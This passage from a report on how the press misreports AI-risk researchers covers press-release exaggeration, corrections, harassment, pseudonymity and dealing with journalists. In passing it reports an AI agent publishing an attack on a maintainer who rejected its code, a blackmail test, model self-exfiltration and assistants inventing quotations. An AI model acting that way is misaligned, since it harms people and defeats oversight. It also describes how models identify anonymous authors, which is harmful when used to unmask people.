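Not all the critics had links to the industry. Johnston found heavy posting by people with no known ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger. On the left, Jim Stewartson dismissed safety fears as industry hype. Johnston also acknowledged that many well-funded groups were working hard to spread their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

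In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) made the case about money in detail. Goertzel develops AI himself, so he is not a neutral critic, but he named sources that others can check. In 2021, before he worked at any frontier lab, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics through technology, which had reportedly received money from two funds run by effective altruists. In 2022 Coxon received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the movement's largest donors. Goertzel admitted that he could not confirm the amount, because the records of individual recipients no longer seemed to be public.

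He concluded that Coxon held these views before he joined the labs and deliberately timed his departure, and was not an ordinary programmer who had become frightened by his own work. Hindustan Times reported in its profile that some groups that spread the thread also have funders with ties to effective altruism.

This is useful to readers who took Coxon for a neutral witness, and he could have mentioned it. But he did not say in the thread that his work had converted him, and a person can hold a view for years and be right. There is also little evidence about his motives. Goertzel noted that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, had encouraged people to join the labs and change them from within, but this does not show that Coxon took his jobs for that reason.

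Paddo replied that Coxon's background matters little, because people still employed at the labs had confirmed his account. That reply works well against the charge that he invented the fear inside the companies, but less well against the charge that everyone involved belongs to one small community. Hindustan Times reports that Hubinger is a fellow of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Agreement among people who have read the same arguments for years is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the conclusion separately.

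### Anthropic's response and the political reaction

Anthropic said little as a company. The Next Web found no corporate response on 9 September, and paddo reported only a brief statement to CBS about the strength of Anthropic's safeguards. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which raised some of the same concerns as Coxon, including AI that improves itself. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

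Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about how to respond to it. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Paddo thought Amodei had lost nothing by agreeing. That is a little harsh, since a chief executive who admits such a danger strengthens the case for regulating his company. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed finding ways to pace development, according to Johnston.

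Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but thought predictions of armageddon were irresponsible. People also circulated a quotation in which Huang supposedly called the thread "outlandish". Paddo could not find the original source and declined to use the quotation.

Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, responded, "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" development. Johnston cited Blue Rose Research polling in which public attention to AI grew more in one week than in the previous year.

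There is more evidence that the thread changed what politicians talked about than that it changed any law. Senator Bernie Sanders was already preparing a bill to pause AI development before the thread, and members of the House had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. The thread gave supporters of such bills a much larger audience, but it also gave opponents a person and a movement to attack.

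### Coxon at Stanford

That autumn Coxon spoke at Stanford University with Robert Reich, a political scientist there. Coxon had left Anthropic before earning any equity but still owned shares in OpenAI, and Reich asked why he had not given them up. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered. "I agree, it's blood money." NDTV opened its report with the first four words of his answer.

The fuller exchange does not make Coxon's answer look better. He said he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything. When Reich suggested that giving it away would make him more credible, Coxon agreed but said Reich could also stop asking. Reich called that a dodge, and Coxon said, "Yeah." The short quotation is a fair report of his answer, though readers who saw only the quotation would not learn that he had given up Anthropic equity. NDTV explained the difference. The shares also give him a reason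 to keep quiet, since a ban on improving models would probably lower their value, so they are better evidence of hypocrisy than of a motive to exaggerate.

Coxon also told the Stanford audience, "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving." He had not been convinced that he would have less impact by staying to do safety research, and he did not rule out returning to a lab. He did not withdraw his warning about AI, and he still criticized the companies, saying they paid lip service to slowing down so that their employees would not leave in large numbers.

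## How often researchers are misreported, and what corrections achieve

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often the press misreports researchers, because accurate quotes rarely become stories. Nobody seems to have counted how often the press misreports people who write about AI risk, or AI researchers in general. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) offers language technology researchers advice on talking to journalists, and found that little such advice existed, but it doesn't measure how often they are misreported. The best figures come from medicine, where a group at Cardiff University has compared thousands of news stories with the research behind them.

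Figures from medicine may not fully apply to AI. Exaggerated medical stories usually make a finding sound more useful than it is, which seldom hurts the scientist, but a newspaper that exaggerates a warning about AI makes the researcher look like a crank.

### Exaggeration that begins in the press release

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles they described and the 668 news stories that followed. They checked whether each press release or news story gave readers advice that the article had not given, claimed a cause where the scientists had found only a correlation, or applied a result from animals to people. They counted a text as exaggerated only if it went further than the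 article, so they did not count any exaggeration in the article itself.

Between 33 and 40 per cent of the press releases exaggerated, depending on the type of claim. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study using 2014 and 2015 releases from the same universities. The table shows the share of news stories that made stronger claims than the journal article.

| Type of exaggeration | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release did not | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release did not |
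|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal result applied to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The 2011 figures for causal claims suggest that roughly seven in ten exaggerated news stories followed a university press release that had already exaggerated. Of 261 stories, 92 followed an exaggerated release, and about 81% of those (75) exaggerated too. The other 169 followed a release that did not exaggerate, and about 18% of those (30) exaggerated anyway.

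Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the scientists, who normally approve a press release before it goes out. They also pointed out that their evidence is correlational. Some findings may be easy to misreport, and press officers and journalists could then make the same mistake independently.

The later study did not replicate the result for advice, probably because the definition of exaggeration was poor. If a journal article linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a reporter added that nobody should eat too much of it, the coders had to mark that sensible remark as exaggeration.

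It is less clear whether exaggerated press releases get more coverage. Neither British study found a significant difference, but Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 129 releases in which the exaggerated ones were about one and a half times as likely to make the news.

In arguments about AI risk, a researcher's own post often serves as a press release. The headlines about Claude reporting its users left out conditions that Sam Bowman had already left out of his first post.

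### Whether caveats reach the reader

Researchers sometimes fear that a cautious press release will get no coverage. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this in a randomised trial with nine British press offices, covering 312 releases and 2,257 news stories. Before an office sent out a release, the team chose at random which changes to suggest. They suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect, or both. For control releases, they suggested only replacing a word with a synonym.

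The randomised comparison was largely inconclusive about the added sentence. A sentence like it appeared in 15 per cent of stories when the team had planned to suggest one and in 10 per cent when it had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Press offices rejected about four in ten of the suggestions, and some added such sentences unprompted, so the groups ended up too similar for a clear comparison.

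Adams and colleagues then sorted the releases by whether the final version contained such a sentence. When it did, 20 per cent of the stories included one, compared with less than 1 per cent when it didn't. This comparison is no longer randomised, so the two sets of releases may have differed in other ways, but few reporters will add a caveat that the scientists left out.

The trial found no sign that caution reduced news coverage. Of the releases with the extra sentence, 66 per cent made the news, compared with 52 per cent of the rest. In the randomised comparison, the figures were 53 and 56 per cent, which is no real difference.

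Four out of five stories dropped the caveat even when the press release contained it. Stories kept caution more often when it was part of the main claim. Among stories about studies that had found only a correlation, 64 per cent used cautious wording such as "may" or "linked to" when the release did, and 34 per cent when it did not. If a researcher writes that AI could cause a catastrophe and puts "if developers add no new safeguards" in a later sentence, most stories will probably leave that sentence out.

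Practice seems to be improving. In the two years before the trial, fewer than 10 per cent of press releases about correlations warned readers about inferring a cause. During the trial, more than 30 per cent did so before the team suggested anything. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, also reported a fall in overstatement after the 2014 study, though the press offices may have had other reasons to change.

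### How scientists rate their own coverage

Most scientists who deal with journalists seem fairly happy with the result. Hans Peter Peters and colleagues surveyed 1,354 researchers in epidemiology and stem cell science in France, Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States, and published the results in *Science* in 2008. According to CORDIS's *Scientists' contacts with media mostly positive, survey reveals*, 57 per cent were mostly pleased with their latest experience and 6 per cent mostly dissatisfied. On the whole, they disagreed that journalists had distorted what they said. Almost half thought media work had been mostly good for their careers, and 3 per cent thought it mostly bad.

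Yet 90 per cent of the same scientists named incorrect quotation as a risk. Some of that fear may come from stories about colleagues. Steve Miller, one of the study's authors, had often heard such stories and was surprised by how few of the people he surveyed had one of their own.

A scientist may be satisfied with an inaccurate story if it makes her work sound more important than it is. Also, Peters and colleagues asked about dealings with journalists, in which the scientist has a chance to explain, but reporters could quote Bowman's post or *AI 2027* without speaking to anyone.

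A newer survey, *Trust undone* (Marcinkowski, de Haas and Kohler, 2026), found much less confidence. It covered 4,089 scientists at German institutions in spring 2023. Each scientist imagined being approached by a journalist from a particular type of news outlet and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the journalist would treat them properly. The average was 2.5 for reporting their information correctly and 2.3 for focusing on the important facts. National newspapers scored 2.8 for correct reporting and tabloids 1.9.

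These results do not show that coverage got worse between 2008 and 2023, because Peters asked about something that had happened, while Marcinkowski and colleagues asked what people expected to happen, "based on what you have experienced or heard". Only 9 per cent of those invited completed the German questionnaire. The German survey is better evidence about the effects of distrust. Scientists who disliked the coverage of the COVID-19 pandemic tended to trust journalists less, and those who trusted journalists less were less willing to talk to them. But trust accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in willingness, so most of the reluctance must have other causes.

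*Coping with an antagonistic climate*, a 2025 study based on interviews with researchers who had faced hostility, includes several accounts of misreporting. One researcher gave an interview and then found that the outlet had reused the quotations out of their original context. Another saw politicians use an oversimplified version of their findings against an environmental organisation. A third had never spoken to the columnist who misdescribed their work, and did not try to correct the column. Several became wary of the media as a result. There were too few interviews to estimate how often researchers are misreported.

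### Readers who never open the article

An accurate article does little good to someone who sees only its headline. In *Social Clicks*, Gabielkov, Ramachandran and colleagues (2016) tracked links on Twitter to five large news outlets for a month and found that 59 per cent of the shared links got no clicks. This figure counts links, but it is often misreported as the percentage of people who share articles without reading them. Most of the links without clicks had been shared by accounts with few followers.

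In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020, and found that about three quarters of the shares came from people who had not clicked the link. Some of them may have read the article elsewhere. Much of the material was political, and people may be more careful with other subjects.

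If sharing works at all like this for AI news, an explanation in the body of an article reaches only a fraction of the people who see the headline. The BBC explained that Claude had been left with only two choices in the blackmail test, and VICE quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's disputed passages at length, but readers had to click on a misleading headline to see either.

### What a correction does to belief

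Psychologists have studied corrections for decades, mostly with invented news. In an experiment from *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still cited the paint and gas when asked to explain the smoke or the explosions. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

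Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. People who had read a false claim and then its correction remained slightly closer to the false claim than people who had never read it. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 would mean that the correction had worked completely. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error, and worse after a delay, after the false claim had been repeated, or when the claim had come from a credible source.

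Most of these conditions work against a researcher who has to correct a respected newspaper from a personal account.

Chan and Albarracín (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, were more pessimistic. They combined 74 reports covering 60,861 participants and found that corrections moved beliefs by 0.19 standard deviations on average, with a margin of error that included zero. If people rated their belief in a claim from 0 to 100, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 25, an effect of that size would lower the average rating by about 5 points.

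The two results differ partly because false claims about real scientific controversies are harder to correct than false details in a story about a warehouse, in which readers have no stake. Chan and Albarracín found that corrections worked better when they were detailed and when the issue had not become politically polarised. A researcher can control how detailed a correction is. AI risk became more polarised in the autumn of 2026, when the White House and the industry's political groups joined the argument, so corrections may now work less well than they did for Geoffrey Hinton in 2023.

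### How far a correction travels

Readers also have to see the correction. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, a false rumour spread on Twitter that an eight-year-old girl had died running the race. In *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014) counted about 44 tweets repeating the rumour for every tweet correcting it. They chose rumours that had spread widely, so the usual ratio is probably less extreme.

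In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people on Twitter. People often cite this as evidence that corrections spread more slowly than the errors they correct, but the study compared true and false stories on a wide range of subjects, and a correction is different from a true story. Nobody seems to have compared the audience for a misquotation of a scientist with the audience for the scientist's reply, which is the comparison that would matter most here.

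### When the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists declined to correct

An editor may also refuse to publish a correction. In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about threats to humanity, ran an article by Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism. Torres wrote that the philosopher William MacAskill, in his book *What We Owe the Future*, had thanked five climate experts who had never advised him. John Halstead, who had written a report on climate change for the book, published an open letter to the magazine's climate editor, Dawn Stover.

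According to Halstead, Stover had asked about the accusation before publication, and he and MacAskill had told her it was false. Their team had consulted about 106 experts, including four of the five. The fifth had been too busy to comment, and the team had credited that person by mistake, which they promised to fix in later editions. The Bulletin published the accusation anyway and repeated it in a tweet. Halstead offered to provide evidence and asked for a correction and an apology.

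The Bulletin declined to give either, saying that an editor's note with the article already provided balance. Halstead replied that, by this standard, a magazine could print any false claim as long as a note beside it contradicted the claim.

In the Bulletin's defense, it asked for the other side before publication and printed the denial, which is more than the Guardian did for its critics at the AI Futures Project. The accusation was also partly right, since one of the five names should not have been in the acknowledgements. But whether an expert had sent comments on a draft is a question of fact, which the Bulletin could have answered with four emails instead of presenting both sides as it would for a difference of opinion. The note also didn't help people who saw only the tweet.

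A public correction tells some people about a false claim for the first time, and people on Halstead's own side disagreed about whether that was a good thing in his case. On the forum where he posted his letter, one member sympathised but would rather never have heard of the article, and worried that such posts gave Torres attention. Another was glad of the letter because it had led him to warn acquaintances who later came across Torres's work.

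### How many scientists face harassment

The most quoted figures on harassment come from the journal *Nature*. In *'I hope you die'* (2021), Nogrady reported on a survey of 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19. Of these, 22 per cent had received threats of physical or sexual violence, 15 per cent had received death threats, and six said someone had physically attacked them.

Nature reached the scientists mostly through organisations that put journalists in touch with experts, and answering was voluntary. People with a bad experience had more reason to reply. So the survey shows that around 50 scientists had received death threats, which is serious whatever the total, but it does not show that 15 per cent of scientists who speak in public can expect them.

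The journal Science surveyed a broader sample, writing to 9,585 people who had published research on COVID-19, whether or not they had appeared in the media (O'Grady 2022, *In the line of fire*). Of the 510 who replied, 38 per cent, or about 194 people, had experienced at least one kind of attack, from insults to death threats. If nobody who ignored the survey had been attacked, the rate among everyone contacted would be about 2 per cent, so we can't tell from the survey how common attacks were among all COVID-19 researchers.

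Comparisons between groups within a survey are more useful than overall rates, because people with bad experiences probably reply more often in every group. For *Global Hating* (2023), the campaign group Global Witness asked 468 climate scientists about online abuse. Overall, 39 per cent had experienced it because of their work, compared with 73 per cent of those who appeared in the media at least once a month. Visibility probably brings abuse, although scientists who take on the most contentious subjects may attract both more abuse and more invitations to speak.

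Mede and Volk (2026), in *Public backlash against science communicators*, interviewed 15 people who handle communications for universities and set out criteria for separating legitimate criticism from harassment. Survey counts of "attacks" that don't make this distinction may include both harsh reviews and death threats. Harassment figures are also a very poor measure of how often researchers are misquoted, because some of the people who threatened scientists over COVID-19 had understood the advice and hated it.

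No comparable survey of AI researchers seems to exist. The insults that followed Jacob Coxon's thread and the demands that Anthropic fire Bowman show that such hostility occurs, but both cases involve the kind of person who is most visible.

### Quotations invented by machines

AI assistants are a new source of misquotation. When they summarise articles to answer questions about the news, they sometimes put quotation marks around words that nobody said. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, measured this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and assessed 2,709 answers.

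They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, most often with the sources. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 per cent had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy. The rate was 20 per cent for Gemini and 4 per cent for Copilot.

Some of the quotations seem to have been entirely invented, but others were paraphrases in quotation marks. The leader of a British trade union had said that its members could not afford "savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as saying "drastic pay reductions". ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's remark to President Zelensky, although the article it cited had the right name.

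These figures are for answers about general news in May and June 2025, when the models were much weaker than today's. BBC journalists found significant problems in 37 per cent of answers this time, down from 51 per cent six months earlier, so the assistants were already improving. A Polish version of the study had similar results to the international one (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*). Neither study included questions about scientists, who might be misreported more often because their claims are harder to paraphrase.

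On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular program for drawing graphs. The article was about an attack on Shambaugh published by a user he identified as an AI agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes how he had turned down the agent's change to the code before the attack.

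Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said those things, according to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*. Two days after publication, Ars Technica replaced the article with a note from its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher. The site's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards" and said the case appeared to be isolated. Ars Technica later fired the reporter, Benj Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

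Other outlets besides Ars Technica have done this. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a list of such mistakes in the trade magazine Press Gazette, includes a New York Times article. It quoted the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre, but the words came from an AI tool's summary of his views.

Shambaugh got a full retraction in two days, far more than Halstead or the AI 2027 team got. His complaint was much easier to check because it was about whether he had said the words attributed to him.

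## What researchers and institutions do to limit the harm

Few researchers will get a full retraction in two days, as Scott Shambaugh did, so most precautions have to come before publication. Hardly anyone has tested these precautions. Apart from the British trial of press releases and some recent research on anonymity, the evidence for them is mainly the experience of the people who recommend them.

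### Choosing the place and keeping to one's expertise

A researcher who publishes on a specialist forum rather than on X avoids some context collapse, because most of her first readers share her vocabulary, but she gives up much of the audience that a warning about AI might need to reach. The protection is also weak, since anyone can copy a forum post into a tweet. Helen Toner wrote for academics and still had to answer to Sam Altman for it. Private messages can leak too. After Jacob Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public", and The Irish Times printed the message in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

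It makes sense to publish a text somewhere that suits its first readers, and to add two or three lines at the top telling everyone else what kind of text it is and which ordinary words have a special meaning in it. The lines take almost no effort to write, but a screenshot of a later paragraph will omit them.

Researchers are also commonly advised to keep to their expertise. A former physicist who works on messaging for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, tells AI experts to stay out of unrelated political disputes in public. Part of the audience may stop listening, and opponents can use one partisan remark to dismiss the whole field. In a public conversation with Senator Bernie Sanders, Geoffrey Hinton remarked that talk alone could get people to invade the Capitol. Sanders changed the subject, though he probably shared Hinton's politics.

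An awkward pause is not much evidence. Some readers replied that audiences guess an expert's politics anyway, and that supposedly neutral experts lost public trust during the pandemic. Another pointed out that the subject was already becoming partisan, since Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had attacked effective altruism about an hour before the advice appeared.

The rule also raises the question of who is an expert on AI risk. One reader noted that Hinton and Yann LeCun know how to make neural networks perform well, but may not learn much about superintelligence from that. If everyone kept strictly to what they had studied, hardly anyone could discuss systems that do not exist yet. A researcher can instead say which part of a claim rests on her own work and which part is a more general judgement.

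### Writing under a pseudonym

A pseudonym protects an author from employers and harassers, but it doesn't prevent misreading. It also makes a warning less persuasive, because readers cannot check who is giving it. Some people still choose anonymity, as did all the current OpenAI employees who signed the *Right to Warn* letter in 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’*.

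Language models have made anonymity a much weaker protection. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of suspects, and asked who had written it. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the author of 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Those reviews had never been public, so the model relied on what it had learned about the reviewers elsewhere.

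How much a person has published makes a great difference:

| Author | Share of texts for which Fable 5.2 named the author |
|---|---|
| Reddit user with more than 500 posts in that forum in the past year | 69% |
| Reddit user with 1 to 50 posts there | 13% |
| Reddit user with no recent activity there | 2% |
| Fiction writer with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site | 100% |
| Fiction writer with no Goodreads profile | 4% |

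The Reddit figures are less alarming than they look, because the right answer was a username, not the person behind it. The peer reviews are a closer comparison for a well-known safety researcher who opens an anonymous account. A junior employee who has published little is still fairly hard to recognise this way, but an employer searching for the author among its staff would start with a short list, which the models in this study did not have.

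Disguising the style helps only in part. When Desai and colleagues had an AI rewrite a smaller set of private reviews, two models' accuracy at identifying the reviewers fell from about 41 to 15 per cent. But in a test on 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 32 before the stories were rewritten and still identified 27 or 28 afterwards. Deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them. Writing briefly and leaving out references to one's own work helps. In a set of published reviews, Fable 5.2 identified 80 per cent of the reviewers who cited themselves and 17 per cent of the others.

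Models with web access can also search for the person behind an account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify them. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and each profile cost $1 to $4. These users had not been trying to hide, so they were easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. A wrong match could also lead to someone being blamed for a post they did not write.

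### Drafting a sentence that survives alone

A writer should expect someone to quote a sentence without the ones around it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that AI causes a disaster killing more than a million people by 2035 if governments adopt no new safety rules, and 3 per cent if they do. Here are three ways she could write this hypothetical estimate.

| Draft | Likely quotation | What the quotation keeps |
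|---|---|---|
| "There is a 15 per cent chance of an AI disaster that kills more than a million people. I mean by 2035, and only if governments adopt no new safety rules." | The first sentence | The size of the disaster, but not the date or the condition about rules |
| "If governments adopt no new safety rules, there is a 15 per cent chance that an AI disaster will kill more than a million people by 2035." | Everything after the first comma | The size and the date, but not the condition about rules |
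| "New safety rules would cut the chance of an AI disaster killing more than a million people by 2035 from 15 per cent to 3." | The whole sentence | The size, the date and the condition |

The third draft works because the rules are the subject of the sentence, so a reporter who quotes the researcher on the 15 per cent has to mention them too. A headline writer can still paraphrase it as "15% chance of AI disaster". The third draft also commits the researcher to more than the first, since she has to defend a second number and the claim that rules would make that much difference.

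None of the drafts makes clear that the figure is a judgement and not a measurement, which was Jake Gold's complaint about such estimates. She could begin with "My guess is that", but those words are easy to cut.

The trial of press releases gives this method some support, because caution was most likely to be kept when it was in the main claim. Researchers can also list the conclusions that their evidence does not support, as METR did with its study of developers. Such a list can help, but it takes up space and nobody has tested it properly.

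Some lab researchers protect themselves with jargon. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind explained that "self-exfiltration" makes a worse headline than "escape the data center", though the two mean much the same thing. Jargon protects researchers by making their claims dull or obscure, so it is a poor choice for anyone who wants the public to understand.

### Agreeing terms with a journalist

In an interview, someone else chooses which of the researcher's words to print. The usual terms for how a journalist may use those words are vague, and even sources who use the terms confidently may misunderstand them.

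| Term | What the journalist may normally publish |
|---|---|
| On the record | The source's words and name |
| On background | The information, and perhaps the words, attributed to an agreed description such as "a researcher at the company" |
| Deep background | The information, but without attributing it to any person or organisation |
| Off the record | Nothing from the conversation itself, though the journalist may look for someone else to confirm it |

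A reporter who covers AI advises sources to avoid journalistic jargon and ask how they will be described and whether they will be quoted or paraphrased. "A safety researcher at OpenAI" is more credible than "a person familiar with the matter", but it fits fewer people, so the source is easier to identify.

A source needs the journalist's agreement before saying anything sensitive, because otherwise the conversation is on the record. In 2025 Lindsey Halligan, a federal prosecutor, messaged a reporter about one of her cases and said only afterwards that the exchange was off the record. The reporter had not agreed to that and published the exchange. Off-the-record agreements depend mostly on journalists' reputations, and they cover only publication, so a source who does not want the reporter to tell anybody about the conversation has to ask for that separately.

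A recording protects against invented quotations. One writer who has dealt with journalists for years gives interviews only in writing or with a recording. He noticed that people who complained "I never said that" had usually spoken without one. His impression comes from stories he had heard, but it makes sense, since a reporter who knows that a recording exists has good reason to check the quotation. In California, where several frontier labs have their headquarters, recording a confidential conversation requires everyone's consent.

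He got fewer interviews under the rule, because many reporters lost interest when he insisted on text. They have reasons to prefer a call, since a written answer gives the source time to polish it and hides tone of voice. Recording the call doesn't prevent quotation out of context, because an out-of-context quotation still matches the recording.

Sources can ask to check their quotations before publication, though some outlets forbid it. Asking the reporter to explain the main point back during the call is usually easier. The reporter's editor may still misunderstand it, so it also helps to choose one to three points beforehand and repeat them.

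### Whether to talk to journalists at all

Many people in AI safety advise against talking to journalists, often because of what happened to the blogger Scott Alexander. He wrote Slate Star Codex under his first and middle names, partly to keep it separate from his work as a psychiatrist. In June 2020 he took the blog down because Cade Metz, who later covered Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google, planned to print his surname in The New York Times. The article, published in February 2021, included his surname. It also reported that Alexander had once aligned himself with Charles Murray, and then mentioned Murray's claims about race and intelligence. Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray about poverty.

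*Some ideas for interacting with reporters*, a forum post written with that affair in mind, suggests demanding that the reporter promise in writing to link prominently to one's own account, keeping screenshots of everything the reporter says, and offering the story to the reporter's competitors. One commenter compared reporters to the police and said "Most people should just not" talk to them unless they had a specific reason to take the risk. Another said that reporters in three countries had made up half of each story and twisted the rest.

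Others in the same discussion disagreed. One had always found reporters helpful, and their stories had sold his products. Another thought the post greatly overestimated how much control a source has. The post had suggested, mostly as a joke, giving absurdly exact forecasts, such as a world population of six thousand in 2050, so that careful readers would check them. He expected a journalist given such a forecast to write only that the population would fall massively.

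Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, talks to journalists as much as possible, without an agenda, and answers what they ask. She estimates that she has spoken to perhaps hundreds of them, and she can recall about two cases that felt unfair or unfriendly. The New Yorker called her "an oversharer", which she considered accurate.

Grace does not claim that this is safe for other people. She wondered whether journalists liked her, or could tell which sources saw them as enemies. She may also be less upset than others by coverage that makes her look odd, in which case her record partly reflects her tolerance. But most scientists in the 2008 survey were pleased with their latest contact with the media, which suggests that she is not a rare exception.

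The reporter who explained the terms also argued against silence, because journalists will then rely on company press officers and people who dismiss the risks. He gave the example of a CNN report on the suicide of a ChatGPT user, in which one anonymous former OpenAI employee connected the case to wider worries about safety. He thought a source could benefit from an article even if it misquoted her. A critic replied that even if reporters get only a tenth of the facts wrong, that tenth could be the most important. The reporter expected errors mainly in passages that get little scrutiny, such as a hurried explanation of how a model works.

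People who disagree about whether to talk to reporters often have different kinds of article in mind. Alexander was the subject of the Times article, while most of the reporters who call Grace want to know about her research. A source can ask what the article is about and who else the reporter is talking to. A researcher has much more reason to refuse if the article is about her, but it may run anyway, relying on other people's accounts of her.

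### After publication

An author who is misquoted should send the reporter and editor her original words and ask for a correction. If the quotation is accurate but out of context, it will probably help more to post the full passage, with the omitted condition near the top. Studies suggest that corrections work better when they are quick and detailed.

Silence is often better than a reply when few people have seen the error. A researcher with 20,000 followers who rebuts a post that 300 people saw will introduce most of her readers to the accusation. It also makes sense to ignore people who understood her and are only being abusive.

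If the original wording caused the misunderstanding, the author should change it and show the change. In the post about reporters, for example, the author had suggested telling journalists politely that their profession was untrustworthy. He left the suggestion visible, with a note saying that commenters had changed his mind, and added at the top that he had not meant the advice for less fraught situations. Readers can therefore see what he used to think, which helps protect him from accusations of hiding it.

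Deleting a post makes sense if it reveals a private address or confidential information, because the harm grows the longer the post stays up. In other cases, deleting a post invites suspicion, as Sam Bowman found. Authors who delete a misleading post can reduce suspicion by publishing the old wording beside the new.

Authors also have a duty to say publicly when their older writing no longer holds, because readers will go on quoting it as their view. The philosopher William MacAskill explained on a podcast in 2022 that his 2015 book, *Doing Good Better*, had covered a narrower range of causes than he and his colleagues cared about. He had wanted more on animals, but the publisher feared it would seem too weird. One critic thought he should have told readers much sooner. A dated note on the old text is more useful for this than a sequel or an interview, because people will find it there.

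The duty to admit a change of mind also applies to open letters a researcher has signed. One person who signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause later wrote on a forum that it now seemed "a bit premature" and might have used up political will. Admitting this gives critics something to quote, but it also makes the person's other judgements more credible.

### What employers check and allow

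In pre-publication review, an employer checks a text before its author may publish it. The review can catch a missing caveat or a trade secret, but it can also suppress an unwelcome result. In December 2025, Landymore summarised Wired's reporting that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do (*OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*). Wired's sources said at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was turning into the company's propaganda arm.

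Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then told staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on hard subjects, because it was itself putting AI into the world. The company can pursue that reasonable aim without holding back bad news. The reports concern economics research at one company, so they are weak evidence that labs have tightened review of safety research.

Labs usually control interviews more closely than posts. A job advert from Anthropic describes communications staff who answer media requests and prepare executives for interviews. The DeepMind researcher believed that large companies generally let employees speak to journalists or on podcasts only if they trust them not to produce an embarrassing headline. Communications departments often demand the right to edit a podcast. In his view, giving an interview without permission is much more serious than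 posting something provocative on X, and someone who causes trouble in an interview probably won't be allowed to give another.

Many employees add a short note that their views are their own, so a careful reader knows the company has not adopted them. But reporters still gave Evan Hubinger's estimate extra weight, even though he qualified it with "I personally."

In media training, speakers usually prepare a few points and practise returning to them. One technique for live television is to acknowledge the question and then move on to a prepared point. This can get an important qualification into a short interview, but it sounds evasive in a longer conversation.

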